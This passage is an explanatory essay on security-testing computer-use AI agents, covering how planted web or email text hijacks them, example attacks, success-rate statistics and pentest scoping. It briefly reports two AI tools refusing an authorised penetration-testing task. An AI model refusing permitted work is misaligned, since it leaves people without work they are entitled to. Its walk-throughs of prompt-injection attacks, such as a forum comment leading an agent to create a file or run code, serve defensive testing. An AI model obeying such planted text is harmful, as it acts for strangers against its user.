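# What a Few Hours of Security Testing Can Show About a Computer-Use AI Agent

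## Computer-use agents, planted instructions and the three claims a test can make

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out a user's task, such as installing a program, by viewing a screen or web page and acting through the mouse, keyboard, browser or terminal. While working, the agent may read web pages, emails or files that strangers can write to. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in this content to try to get the agent to follow them.

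Companies that deploy or sell these agents want to know how exposed they are, and some have a day or less to find out. A short assessment is a security test limited to a few hours, or at most about one working day. This is short even compared with an ordinary penetration test (a commissioned attempt to break into a system). How much a short assessment can establish depends on how the agent works, what the tester counts, and which of several quite different claims the tester makes.

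### The loop

The agent is built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and images and generates text in response. The model does not operate the computer directly. Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, a guide for developers building on the company's Claude models, describes an application that sends the model the user's request and a list of 17 available actions, such as taking a screenshot, clicking, typing and scrolling. The model replies with the actions it selects. The application runs them on a machine the developer controls and sends back the results, usually including a new screenshot. This cycle repeats until the model's reply contains no further actions or the loop reaches a limit set by the developer. *Computer use*, the equivalent guide from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, describes the same cycle.

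All of this can happen without the user watching. One request can set off many rounds, and a single reply can contain several actions, so a multi-step operation may finish before anyone sees the next screen. Anthropic therefore tells developers who want a person to confirm consequential actions that the check should come before each action, not before each round.

What the agent reads on the screen is added to the same input as the user's request. In Anthropic's format, screenshots even come in messages with the role label "user", the same label as the person's own request. A tag inside the message marks them as the results of an action, but the tag is also part of the input, and the model may not give it due weight.

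### Why planted text can work

Planted instructions look similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine never treats the contents of the form as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such guarantee can be built into a language model. A model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far, and nothing in that process separates instructions from data. Developers can mark outside text as data, train the model to give priority to the user, or scan for suspicious passages. Each of these makes a successful attack less likely, but David C thinks there is a good chance that none will ever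 rule one out.

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives the same diagnosis for agents, whose design generally requires combining trusted instructions with untrusted material in one input. The consequences are worse for an agent than for a chatbot because an agent can take actions. Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* points out that any page, embedded document or advertisement could contain planted text, and that an attacker who gains influence over the agent can use its ability to fill in forms, download files and open web addresses.

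Anthropic trains its models to resist planted instructions and runs classifiers (programs that flag suspicious inputs) over the screenshots. Its documentation still warns that Claude will sometimes obey commands it comes across in a web page or image, even if the user asked for something different. Nobody can tell from the design when this will happen, so finding out requires testing.

### One attack from start to finish

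In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) built a sealed-off copy of a desktop and several websites for this kind of trial. In one of their scenarios, a user asks the agent to install unfamiliar software. The agent opens a browser and finds a forum thread explaining how to install it. One comment, posted by an attacker, gives genuine installation steps but puts an extra instruction before them, with a reason why it has to come first.

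Suppose the extra step is a harmless one, to create an empty file called marker.txt on the desktop. The agent's next screenshot puts the comment into the model's input, alongside the user's request. The model may follow only the installation steps. It may stop and tell the user that something on the page looks wrong. Or it may open a terminal, create the file, and then install the software as the user asked, which leaves the user little reason to notice the extra step.

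The user controls the request. The firm that deploys the agent controls its configuration, meaning its model, standing instructions, account access and safeguards. A safeguard is a protection outside the model, such as a classifier on incoming text, a block on certain actions or a required confirmation. The forum's operator controls the page and decides who may post. The attacker, whom OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes as a third party, "not the user nor the AI", controls the wording of one comment.

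Liao and colleagues hold their attacker to that limit. The attacker cannot alter the user's request, the agent's prompts or the model, and can write only where the site normally accepts text. The attacker also cannot see the request, so they have to guess from the thread's subject why an agent would be reading the comment. Security researchers call this description of what the attacker knows and can do a threat model. A tester who relaxes it, say by rewriting the whole page, is testing exposure to a more powerful attacker.

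The attack succeeds if marker.txt exists when the agent has finished, which a short script can check. Whether the agent also installed the software does not affect the score. An attempt in which the agent tries to create the file but gets the command wrong does not count as a success, but Liao and colleagues record it separately because a more capable agent might get the command right.

The choice of extra action affects whether the agent asks the user first. In its guide, OpenAI tells developers to treat only the user's direct instructions as permission, and to have the agent ask the user immediately before it installs or runs newly downloaded software. In the example, the user would approve the software, having asked for it. Creating an empty file is not on the guide's list of actions to confirm, so the planted step could go through without a question. If the planted instruction had been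 to install a second program, the safeguard would have applied, and the outcome would have depended on whether the user read the message before clicking.

### Scenarios, attempts and two success rates

A scenario is one combination of user task, place where the attacker can plant text, attacker's goal and agent configuration. Moving the planted text in the forum example to an email, replacing the empty file with a stolen password, or switching on another confirmation would create a different scenario. CAISI builds its evaluations from a similar unit, which pairs a legitimate user task with a malicious "injection task". The number of scenarios grows quickly. Liao and colleagues started from nine user tasks and 24 attacker goals, which make 216 pairs before anyone varies the wording or the configuration.

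An attempt is one execution of the agent in one scenario with one planted text. A single attempt per scenario is weak evidence because a language model's output varies between executions. Given the same request and comment, the agent may ignore the extra step in one attempt and carry it out in the next.

These two units give two rates. The attempt success rate is the share of all attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. The scenario success rate is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds, and it can't be interpreted without the number of attempts per scenario. In an invented test with 20 scenarios and five attempts at each, six of the 100 attempts succeed, so the attempt success rate is 6%. The scenario success rate is 10% if five of the successes are in one scenario and the sixth is in another, and 30% if all six are in different scenarios.

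The scenario rate also climbs with persistence alone. If each attempt in a scenario has the same chance *p* of succeeding, independently of the others, then the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If *p* is 10%, the chance that at least one attack succeeds is 10% for one attempt, 41% for five and 93% for 25. The chance rises only because there are more attempts, since the agent is equally vulnerable to each one.

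Researchers report both kinds of figure as an "attack success rate". In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) liken mixing up the two to comparing two-year survival under one medical treatment with three-year survival under another. Their main example is jailbreaking, where the person typing tries to get forbidden output from a model, but the same arithmetic applies to planted text. Liao and colleagues run every example three times and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds, so their figure is a scenario-style rate at three attempts.

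Which rate matters depends on the attacker's situation. The attempt rate matters to an attacker who has one chance at a single user. An attacker who plants a forum comment can leave it up for months while many agents read it, so one success in 25 may be enough.

### Who buys a test

One kind of buyer is a firm about to use or sell an agent. Perplexity hired a security company to examine its browser, which has a built-in AI agent, before launch, as Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) recounts. The consultancy Milliman developed an agent in-house and had an outside company attack it.

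Another is a vendor that needs to fill in a customer's questionnaire, preferably soon. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, publishes one with 320 questions about AI systems, for self-assessment and for outside evaluators. The matching list of security controls includes prompt injection among the threats. American universities have their own questionnaire, EDUCAUSE's *Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit*, which covers technology suppliers' cybersecurity and privacy practices.

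HackerOne's *From Guardrails to Proof* advertises prompt-injection testing of agents as a way to move "from assumptions to proof", with evidence suitable for auditors and company leadership. But a tester who reports "coverage" of prompt injection could mean that the agent has a weakness, that attacks on it succeed at a certain rate, or that no serious weakness remains. Most buyers probably hope to hear the last of these.

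### A weakness exists

This is the easiest claim to support. If marker.txt appears on the desktop, and appears again when the tester repeats the scenario, the agent can be made to obey a forum comment. Chouldechova and colleagues describe much of red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) as this kind of "existence proof" and exempt it from their complaints about statistics because it doesn't measure anything.

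A successful attack needs a good record of the request, the planted text, where it was planted, the configuration and the state of the machine afterwards. Because these models vary so much, the result counts as reproducible if someone else who follows the record can get the same outcome within a reasonable number of attempts, even if some attempts fail. The attack also has to stay within the threat model. If the tester edited a part of the page that no outsider can edit, the result may still reveal something about the model, but it does not show that a stranger on the forum could do the same.

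### Attacks succeed at a certain rate

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the measured rate as an estimate of a quantity in a wider population, much as the survival rate in a clinical trial estimates survival among future patients. To define that quantity, the tester must specify what counts as success, which goals attackers have and in what proportions, and the conditions under which they work. For an agent, the tester must also specify the users' tasks and the places where text can be planted.

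Suppose a tester picks 20 scenarios because they look promising, and the attacks succeed in six. That result is accurate for those 20 scenarios, but the tester can't use it to estimate what the customer's staff would encounter in an ordinary week. To estimate that, the tester would have to list the tasks that staff actually give the agent and the sites it visits, then sample from the list by a stated rule.

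Unlike the diseases studied in clinical trials, attackers can choose methods that a test did not cover, and testers have no list of future attacks to sample from. Even with careful sampling, any rate therefore applies only to attacks of the kind the tester used. It can change a great deal if the attacker revises the text after seeing how the agent responds.

### No serious weakness remains

More hours of testing would not solve this problem, because it is a logical one. Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, argues that observation can show that a system is insecure but never that it is secure. Calling a system secure is a claim about the indefinite future, and a system with no past incidents could still fail later. Herley mentions using a password of six lowercase letters at a large online shop for 15 years without incident, which nobody would take as evidence that the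 password was strong.

By that standard, no test can ever show that something is secure, yet buyers still have to decide whether to deploy. Herley leaves two options. One is to replace "secure" with a list of goals that a tester can check, such as the agent not creating the file in any of these 40 attempts, but an attacker can succeed with something that is not on the list. The other is to prove that certain outcomes cannot happen, which always requires assumptions about what the attacker cannot do.

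So the claim needs an argument about everything the tester did not try. *Software Assurance Using Structured Assurance Case Models*, a 2010 paper on justifying confidence in software, describes an argument with three parts: a claim, the evidence, and the reasoning that links them, with its conditions and assumptions stated. The claim may be negative, such as that a certain weakness is absent. "We tried 40 comments and none worked" is evidence, but the argument also needs a reason to think that the forty-first would fail. If David C is right about how language models process text, the sensible starting assumption is that some wording will succeed.

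A better argument would rely on a control outside the model. For example, the firm deploying the agent could run it on a machine that blocks every program not on an approved list. A planted instruction to run any other program would then fail however the attacker worded it, and the tester could spend the few hours attacking the block instead of writing comments. The argument still assumes that the block has no gap, that only the firm can change the list, and that no approved program can do the same damage. It also covers only the attacker's goal of running an unapproved program, not other goals such as getting the agent to email out a confidential file. *Guarantees in Security* (2024) proposes that security claims should develop through counterexamples, as scientific theories do. On this view, a successful attack on the block would show which assumption had failed, and the firm would have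 to narrow the claim or repair the block.

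## How penetration tests are scoped, and what a few hours buy against an agent

Before a penetration test starts, the tester and the client agree on what the tester may attack, by what means and for how long. Testers of ordinary software have established methods for this, and a firm that sells short assessments of agents will probably start from them. Some of these methods suit agents well, but others rely on software responding the same way each time to the same attack, which a language model often doesn't do.

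### From a target to days of work

The Penetration Testing Execution Standard (PTES) is a guide based on the experience of working testers. Its section on preparation, *Pre-engagement Interactions*, separates the scope (what the tester will attack) from the rules of engagement (how the tester will attack it).

To estimate the work, the tester sends the client a questionnaire. For a web application, it asks roughly how many pages and login systems the application has, whether the tester will get source code and documentation, and whether the client wants it tested as different kinds of user. These details matter because a price per target can be misleading. In one example, a customer offers $100,000 for a test of 100 IP addresses (network addresses, each typically one machine), or $1,000 each. The same $1,000 for a single business-critical application would leave the tester badly underpaid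 and tempted to do a "less than complete job".

There is no formula for turning the answers into hours. Testers who have done similar work estimate from experience, and others can review the emails and scan logs from their firm's earlier tests. Under PTES, they then add 20% for interruptions, such as a network failure or a serious discovery that leads to meetings with several levels of management. The contract should also have a fixed end date, and any work after it should require a new signed agreement.

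Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues (2008) write in *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide for US government agencies, that the work in a security test grows with the number and variety of components and with how closely the testers have to work with the client's staff. Sampling can reduce the work, because scanning a few machines may be nearly as effective as scanning thousands if the organisation manages them centrally and configures them alike. If time is short, the testers may have to settle for a lighter technique, such as an automated scan for known flaws instead of a penetration test.

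The number of hours needed also depends on what the tester starts with. Some clients give testers only a list of addresses, to imitate an outsider. Others provide an employee's account or even administrator rights. Pulse Security's *Timeboxed Penetration Testing* (2026) explains that source code helps a great deal, because the tester can read the list of entry points instead of guessing them. Server logs also let the tester check whether a test input reached the intended part of the program.

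The rules of engagement cover working hours, machines that are off limits, actions the client forbids and whom to call if something breaks. A client can give permission only for what it owns. If another company hosts the application, the tester needs that company's permission too, usually in writing.

None of this determines what to test first. Pulse Security reviewed five major standards, including PTES and NIST's guide, and found no measurable rule for setting priorities within a test. Its consultants work through four tiers. They first list every interface that accepts data, who can reach it and which controls protect it. Next they check for publicly known flaws in the software's components and test the login and permission checks. Third, they try hostile input systematically, and last, they use any remaining time to widen coverage. They grade their thoroughness in each tier separately,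 from "ideal" to "poor", so a client can tell when the testers examined something only lightly.

### How long tests usually take

Rapid7, a security company, surveyed 206 of its own engagements between June 2019 and June 2020. In a side calculation, it assumed that the average engagement lasted about eight to ten days. Its contracts had clustered around 80 hours, or ten eight-hour days, in earlier years, but in this survey they ranged from about 35 to 150 hours.

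Testers spent perhaps 10% of their time on planning and reconnaissance in network tests, and up to 25% in more elaborate exercises. In an ordinary 80-hour penetration test, 10% is eight hours, so planning and reconnaissance alone can take as long as the longest of the short assessments.

The survey is six years old and covers one company, but the usual length of a penetration test does not seem to have changed much. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) puts it at one to two weeks.

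Some European financial firms have to allow far more time. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires selected banks, insurers and other financial companies to undergo threat-led penetration testing, in which testers imitate real attackers against the firm's live systems and almost none of the staff know about it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) requires the active attack phase to last at least 12 weeks. Before it begins, a separate company typically spends about four weeks gathering intelligence on the firm and its likely attackers. The firm then chooses at least three attack plans, at most one of which may be based on a speculative threat.

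The European Commission chose 12 weeks, based on experience with an earlier testing scheme, so that testers could carry out every stage of an attack and reach the targets agreed in advance. If they still get stuck, the firm can help them, for example by giving them access to an internal network.

This is not a sensible minimum for testing one agent. The regulation distinguishes these exercises from conventional penetration tests, which often examine a single system in isolation, and a short assessment is closer to a conventional test. But both can be reported as "penetration tests", and a buyer may not realise that one took four hours and the other three months.

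### The argument over time limits

Every test has some time limit because no tester can examine everything. Pulse Security describes a client with thousands of machines, dozens of applications and tens of thousands of API endpoints (addresses where programs accept requests from other programs). Checking every way an attacker could get data into these systems would often take months. Even if a system were mathematically proven to behave as intended, people could still misuse it. The company therefore spends the available hours on whatever would do the most harm and whatever an attacker would find easiest, then tells the client what the testers skipped.

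Kates makes a similar case in *Does Time Boxed Pentesting Have Value?*, written for Secure Ideas, which sells such tests. A short test can suit a client that has never been tested and doesn't know where to begin, and testers can learn a lot about a large network from a sample of its machines. Kates adds that clients often give testers details or access that a persistent attacker would probably obtain eventually. This is a fair way to compensate for a short test, as long as the report mentions the help.

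One argument against time limits is that testers must stop at the agreed hour, while attackers "can take whatever time they need", as Scarfone and colleagues put it. OSSTMM, one of the standards that Pulse Security reviewed, treats a time limit as a possible cause of "sampling error", in which the tester sees an unrepresentative part of the system and so misrepresents the whole.

A time-limited penetration test is most dangerous when the tester finds nothing. Reports traditionally list only flaws, so a report on a test that found none may contain very little, and the client may conclude that the system is secure. Pulse Security considers this the worst outcome, since the client may then give the system less scrutiny than before. The worry is realistic because, as Kates notes, testing a sample often satisfies auditors and compliance rules, which leaves the client little reason to ask about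 the rest.

Pulse Security also thinks some tests are too short to be worth selling. If time runs out before the testers have listed the interfaces, they have little basis for any conclusion. The company warns against paying for a one-day assessment that "cannot reasonably evaluate anything" and says a client with so little money would usually do better to set up automated checks it can run repeatedly. This judgement deserves some weight because Pulse Security sells penetration tests and has no obvious motive to talk customers out of buying one.

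Applied directly to agents, it would rule out most short assessments, though that depends on how long the inventory takes. Listing the interfaces of a large company network can take days, but a firm that deploys one agent with a known set of tools and a handful of websites can write most of the list before the test begins. The complaint about clean reports is harder to answer, because a smaller target makes the test more thorough but doesn't stop people from reading too much into a lack of findings.

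### Ten testers on one network

A client who hires one tester also has to hope that another would have reported much the same thing. Lin and colleagues could compare testers because they paid ten cybersecurity professionals $2,000 each to attack the same computer science networks at a large university, which had about 8,000 machines. Each participant had access for four days and could actively work for up to ten hours. That allowed at most four and a half seconds per machine, too little to test them all thoroughly.

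The ten participants submitted 69 valid findings, which covered 49 distinct vulnerabilities. Individual totals ranged from 3 to 13, so no participant found more than 27% of the distinct vulnerabilities.

Most participants found the same two flaws. Eight of the ten, for instance, found they could take over a Windows machine through a remote-control device that required no password. Most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. The time participants spent actively working didn't explain who did well. One strong performer noticed a vulnerable directory server that others reported, made a note to come back to it, but never did.

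They also misjudged how serious their findings were. One participant found that anyone could read a directory of 27,000 users without logging in. The participant rated this "informational", the lowest grade, but the researchers rated it critical.

However, every participant found at least one critical flaw that gave system-level or administrator-level access. Any one of the ten could therefore have shown the university that a serious weakness existed, but a list from only one of them would have left out most of what the others found.

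Lin and colleagues also tested AI agents on the same network. In their own system, ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to others. One version made nine valid findings in ten hours and ranked second overall on a score combining severity and technical difficulty. A version built on a different model made six. Two other AI tools refused the task and found nothing. All of them used models from 2025, and newer models are considerably stronger, so the ranking is out of date.

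ARTEMIS and the human testers missed different weaknesses. ARTEMIS struggled with graphical interfaces and, without hints, missed the takeover that eight of the ten people had found. But both versions of ARTEMIS broke into an old server that none of the people had been able to break into. The people gave up when their web browsers would not load the server's login page because its encryption was outdated. ARTEMIS reached the page with a command-line tool that skipped the security check.

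The researchers then gave ARTEMIS hints about four flaws it had missed. It found each of them at least once, which suggests that it could exploit them but had not looked in the right places. Human testers may well benefit from similar hints, which the client can easily provide.

Ten people are too few for firm statistics, and one of them had done extra reconnaissance before the timed test began. The network was also so large that the participants were bound to spread out. Testers working on a single agent have fewer places to look, so their findings might overlap more. But they can also word a planted instruction in countless ways, which could reduce the overlap, and the study doesn't show which effect would be larger.

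Pulse Security sees wide differences between testing firms as well, and partly blames their reliance on intuition. Testers remember the hunches that proved right and give less attention to what felt vulnerable but turned out to be harmless.

### What carries over to an agent

The inventory needs little change for an agent, whose interfaces are the places where a stranger can plant text. For each one, the tester notes who can write there, what the agent can do while reading it, and which accounts the agent is logged in to.

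Pulse Security's method of setting priorities also works for agents. Its consultants choose which inputs to examine first, rather than which types of flaw to look for, because probing an input takes about the same work whatever the flaw. Most of the effort in testing an agent's inbox goes into setting up the account, the user's request and a believable email. The tester can then try several attack goals with little extra work.

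The rules of engagement need more care than usual. A tester should not plant a hostile comment on a public forum, since the client doesn't own the forum and other people's agents might read the comment. So the tester needs a copy of the site, like the ones Liao and colleagues built. Copies are rarely exact, and Scarfone and colleagues warn that testers can miss vulnerabilities because a test system differs from the real one.

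They also want the plan to list forbidden actions. One of their examples is creating files, which would rule out the marker.txt attack described earlier unless the client made an exception. An exception would be worth making, because PTES recommends proof that "the vault door was opened without taking any of the money", and a harmless file is that sort of proof.

Inside information still saves time, though less than it does with ordinary software. A tester who can see the agent's standing instructions, available actions and safeguards doesn't have to discover them by trial and error, and a record of the screenshots shows whether the planted text ever appeared on screen. But the tester can't read a language model like source code and find the line that makes it follow a stranger's instructions.

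Lists of known flaws are also less useful for testing agents. When testers learn which version of a program a server runs, they can look up its published vulnerabilities in a database, and automated scanners do this in bulk. People also publish texts that have hijacked agents, but whether one works again depends on the user's task, the page and the configuration, so testers can't predict the result from the model's name alone. This makes running a scanner, the usual fallback for short tests, less effective.

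With an agent, testers cannot assume that a flaw, once found, will still be there on the next try. By contrast, several of the participants at the university logged in to a server's management system with the manufacturer's default password, which would have worked for anyone, every time, until somebody changed it.

In the standard penetration testing process that Scarfone and colleagues describe, one successful attack verifies a vulnerability, and if an attack proves impossible, the tester moves on to another. An agent's responses vary between attempts, so one failure is a poor reason to move on.

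Repairs become harder to check for the same reason. Scarfone and colleagues tell testers to verify a repair by repeating the original test exactly. Suppose a planted text succeeds in one attempt out of five, and the firm then makes a change that has no effect. A single repeat of the attack would still fail 80% of the time, and the firm would probably conclude that the repair had worked.

In an ordinary penetration test, the main constraint is the tester's own time. When testing an agent, the tester spends much of the time waiting for it to take screenshots and click through pages. The tester can fit more attempts into the same hours by running several identical copies at once and using a script to check whether each attack succeeded. Hours are therefore a poor measure of how much testing an agent has received, and the number of attempts is a better one.

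### A four-hour budget

The figures in this example are illustrative. Suppose a tester has four hours. Setting up, checking the inventory, confirming any successes and writing the report take 90 minutes, which leaves 150 minutes for attempts. If each attempt takes three minutes, including resetting the machine, the tester can make 50 in sequence, or 400 with eight copies of the agent running side by side.

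Suppose the inventory lists six places where a stranger can plant text and five tasks that staff give the agent. The client is worried about four attacker goals, such as stealing a file or installing a program. It also wants to compare two configurations, one of which makes the agent ask for confirmation before it sends anything. That makes 6 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 240 scenarios.

| | One copy | Eight copies |
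|---|---|---|
| Attempts in 150 minutes | 50 | 400 |
| Scenarios covered at one attempt each | 50 of 240 (21%) | All 240, with 160 attempts to spare |
| Scenarios covered at five attempts each | 10 of 240 (4%) | 80 of 240 (33%) |

Five attempts at every scenario add up to 1,200 attempts. With one copy, they would take 60 hours, not far short of the eight to ten days that Rapid7 assumed for an ordinary penetration test. With eight copies, they would take seven and a half hours, which just fits into a working day if someone else does the preparation. These figures assume a single wording of the planted text in each scenario. Three wordings would triple the work, to 22 and a half hours with eight copies.

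Eight copies also take more preparation than one. Each needs its own machine, accounts and test data, because otherwise a file created by one copy could be counted as a success for another. The company that supplies the model may limit how many requests a customer can send at once. Extra copies also help less when the tester wants to see how the agent responded before writing the next text. A 150-minute test allows at most 50 three-minute rounds of this kind, however many copies are running, and fewer if the tester stops to think between rounds.

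The client could reduce the number of scenarios by dropping a configuration or a goal, but 120 would remain even without the second configuration. With one copy, the tester can either try 50 scenarios once each or try ten of them five times each. Either way, 50 failed attempts would not show that the attacks never work.

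## What repeated attempts show when none succeeds

Fifty failures in a row limit how often an attack can plausibly work. The limit is easy to calculate if every attempt has the same chance of success and no attempt affects the next, but these assumptions are only partly true of agents.

### Why the same attempt can end differently

A language model's replies vary because the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software running it picks one partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, so in theory the same input gives the same output.

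In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on 500 software-repair tasks, ten times each in twelve configurations, for 60,000 runs in total. Within a configuration, the best of the ten rounds beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The spread was no smaller at temperature 0. Bjarnason and colleagues attribute this partly to the software that runs the models, which splits calculations across processors and handles requests in batches. This can cause tiny rounding differences that change which token scores highest. The timing of the agent's tools may add more variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens, and a small early difference could lead to an entirely different way of solving the task.

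A computer-use agent also depends on what is on the screen, and a screenshot taken half a second earlier may show a page that hasn't finished loading. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, repeated desktop tasks from the OSWorld benchmark. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 completed about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts, but only about 36% every time. On about 42% of the tasks, therefore, a single attempt could have either succeeded or failed.

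The researchers then tried to remove the randomness from three smaller models by setting the temperature to 0 and using software whose calculations don't depend on how it batches requests. One of them, OpenCUA, still completed 25.9% of tasks in an average attempt but only 18.0% in all three. The two figures would have matched if the attempts had been identical. In another experiment, the researchers made cosmetic changes to the desktop that were unrelated to the task. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three attempts fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, while the figure for another model, Kimi 2.5, hardly changed.

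Results still vary when the machine is restored between attempts. *SaaS-Bench* (2026) tested browser agents on business applications, which it reset to the same starting state before each task. For the four models with repeated runs, the best of three attempts scored on average about 8 points higher than a single attempt.

An average can also hide this instability. In *ComponentBench* (2026), an agent built on GPT-5 mini passed 52.5% of 278 tasks in each of two consecutive rounds, but 17.3% of the tasks changed outcome between rounds, about 24 in each direction.

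All these experiments measured ordinary work, not attacks. A planted instruction is another task that the agent may or may not carry out, so the results of attacks probably vary too, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### From no successes to an upper bound

If each of *n* independent attempts succeeds with probability *p*, they all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. As with the persistent attacker earlier, the chance of at least one success is

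1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

For the tester, this is the chance of finding the weakness at all.

| True success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 33% |

Fifty attempts will almost certainly expose an attack that works one time in ten, but they will probably miss one that works one time in a hundred.

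After *n* failures, the tester can turn the question round and ask which success rates would have made such a clean result surprising. The usual convention counts a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate still compatible with the result:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 0 successes in 50 attempts, the bound is 5.8%. For 0 in 400, it is 0.75%.

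A shortcut that statisticians call the rule of three gives the approximate bound without a calculator. Taking natural logarithms turns the equation into *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is roughly 3/*n*. That gives 6% for 50 attempts and 0.75% for 400.

The 5.8% is an upper bound on the success rate, not an estimate of it, and the true rate could be zero. The 95% means that if many testers calculated their bounds this way, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true rate. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below 5.8%, because that probability would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand.

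How the tester divided the 50 attempts also matters. If the tester chose the four-hour budget's option of trying ten scenarios five times each, the 5.8% bound applies to the average success rate across the ten. For any single scenario, five failures only bound the success rate at 45%. The attack could work almost half the time in one scenario and never in the other nine, and the average would still be below 5%.

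The formula can also tell a tester how many attempts to plan. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one success when the true rate is 1%, the tester needs

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

and so 299 attempts, the same number that Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives for this standard. At three minutes each, they would take one copy of the agent about 15 hours. Eight copies would need just under two hours, which fits into the 150 minutes available, but only if the tester spends nearly all of that time on a single scenario. For a rate of 0.1%, the number rises to 2,995, or almost 19 hours with eight copies.

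Kaur also works out how far a clean result should change someone's mind. A test of 520 prompts has about a 7% chance of producing no failures if the true failure rate is 0.5%, and a 0.5% chance if the rate is 1%, so a clean result favours the lower rate by roughly 14 to 1. If both rates are ten times smaller, the chances become 77% and 59%, and the same result favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1. Kaur is writing about harmful answers to prompts, but the arithmetic is the same for hijacked agents. A few hundred failed attempts are good evidence that an attack doesn't work often, but very poor evidence about whether it works once in a thousand times.

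### Two bounds for the same result

Published figures sometimes don't match the formula above. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) reports no successes in 140 attempts with hand-written attacks on browser agents, and a 95% upper bound of 2.60%. The formula gives 2.1%.

Both figures are correct. The 2.1% is a one-sided bound, with the whole 5% risk of error placed on setting the limit too low. Saban's figure is the upper end of a two-sided interval, and the usual method for those allows a 2.5% risk of error at each end. The upper end is therefore 1 − 0.025^(1/140), or 2.60%. With no successes, the lower end is zero and cannot be too high, so half of the permitted risk goes unused. The 2.60% is in effect a one-sided bound at 97.5% confidence.

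The gap between the one-sided and two-sided bounds is wider for a short test. After 0 successes in 50 attempts, the one-sided bound is 5.8% and the two-sided bound is 7.1%. If one vendor reports the first and another reports the second, a buyer could mistake the gap for a difference between their agents.

### Six thousand failed emails

In February 2026, Fernando Irarrázaval gave an AI assistant its own email address and invited strangers to trick it into revealing a file of secrets. The assistant, Fiu, ran on OpenClaw, a program for personal AI agents, and used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Its 15 lines of security instructions included never revealing credentials or running code because of an email (Irarrázaval, 2026, *What happens when you put an AI agent's email on Hacker News*). People sent fake emergencies, a bogus compliance audit and a message supposedly from Fiu's future self. Some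 wrote in French, Spanish or Italian.

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Willison, 2026) gives a final count of about 2,000 people and 6,000 attempts, none of which obtained the secret. The attempts cost $500 in model usage, and Google suspended the email account because of the traffic.

For 6,000 attempts, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.05%, or one success in 2,000 attempts. No short assessment could reach a bound nearly that low with the budget described earlier. However, the bound requires 6,000 independent attempts, which the challenge did not provide.

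After a few hundred attacks, Fiu began skipping emails that resembled earlier ones, and Irarrázaval had to restart it several times. Around the 500th email, it wrote in its memory that the volume suggested a "coordinated security exercise". Later senders were therefore attacking an agent already alert to attacks, whereas an ordinary assistant might receive one hostile email among a hundred harmless ones, with no such warning. The emails Fiu skipped also shouldn't count as full attempts.

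Emails from the same sender weren't independent of each other, either. Senders averaged three emails each, and one person sent 20 variations in four minutes. If success depends mostly on the attacker's skill, it makes more sense to count people than emails. Zero successes among 2,000 people puts an upper bound of 0.15% on the share of such people who would get through with about three emails.

Even that figure applies only to this assistant, this secret and the sort of people who took part. Irarrázaval says most of the attacks were one-shot attempts, and a patient attacker exchanging 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous. Fiu didn't answer every message, so many senders got no reply to learn from. Irarrázaval also suspects that nobody succeeded because the model was strong, and would like to try weaker ones.

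More emails of the same kind would have lowered the bound, but it still would not have applied to other attackers. As Kaur points out, a measured rate depends on how testers attack and how they score the result, as well as on the model. *I Think, Therefore I Attack* (Illendula, Livingston and colleagues, 2026) reports no successes in 50 attempts with one wording and a 50% success rate with another that had the same goal and target. The 5.8% bound from the first wording did not hold for the second. Revising an attack can also raise its success rate. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), planted texts worked on at most 4% of tasks as written, but on 31% to 95%, depending on the agent, once the attacker could revise them.

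Willison concludes that 6,000 failures don't rule out success by someone with a more sophisticated approach. He still advises against deploying an agent where a planted instruction could do irreversible damage. His caution looks justified, because in the same month as his post, *BrokenClaw Part 7* (veganmosfet, 2026) reported emails that led an OpenClaw assistant on a newer Claude model to run untrusted code from the internet.

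Willison also reads the result more favourably, as fitting his impression that AI companies' efforts to train models against such attacks have made the attacks much harder to carry out. The numbers support at least a modest version of this. If emails like these had worked even once in a hundred times, 6,000 of them would almost certainly have produced a success, even allowing for the doubts about independence. Irarrázaval gives part of the credit to the 15 lines of instructions, but he didn't run the challenge without them, so their contribution is unknown.

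### When the tester resends one text

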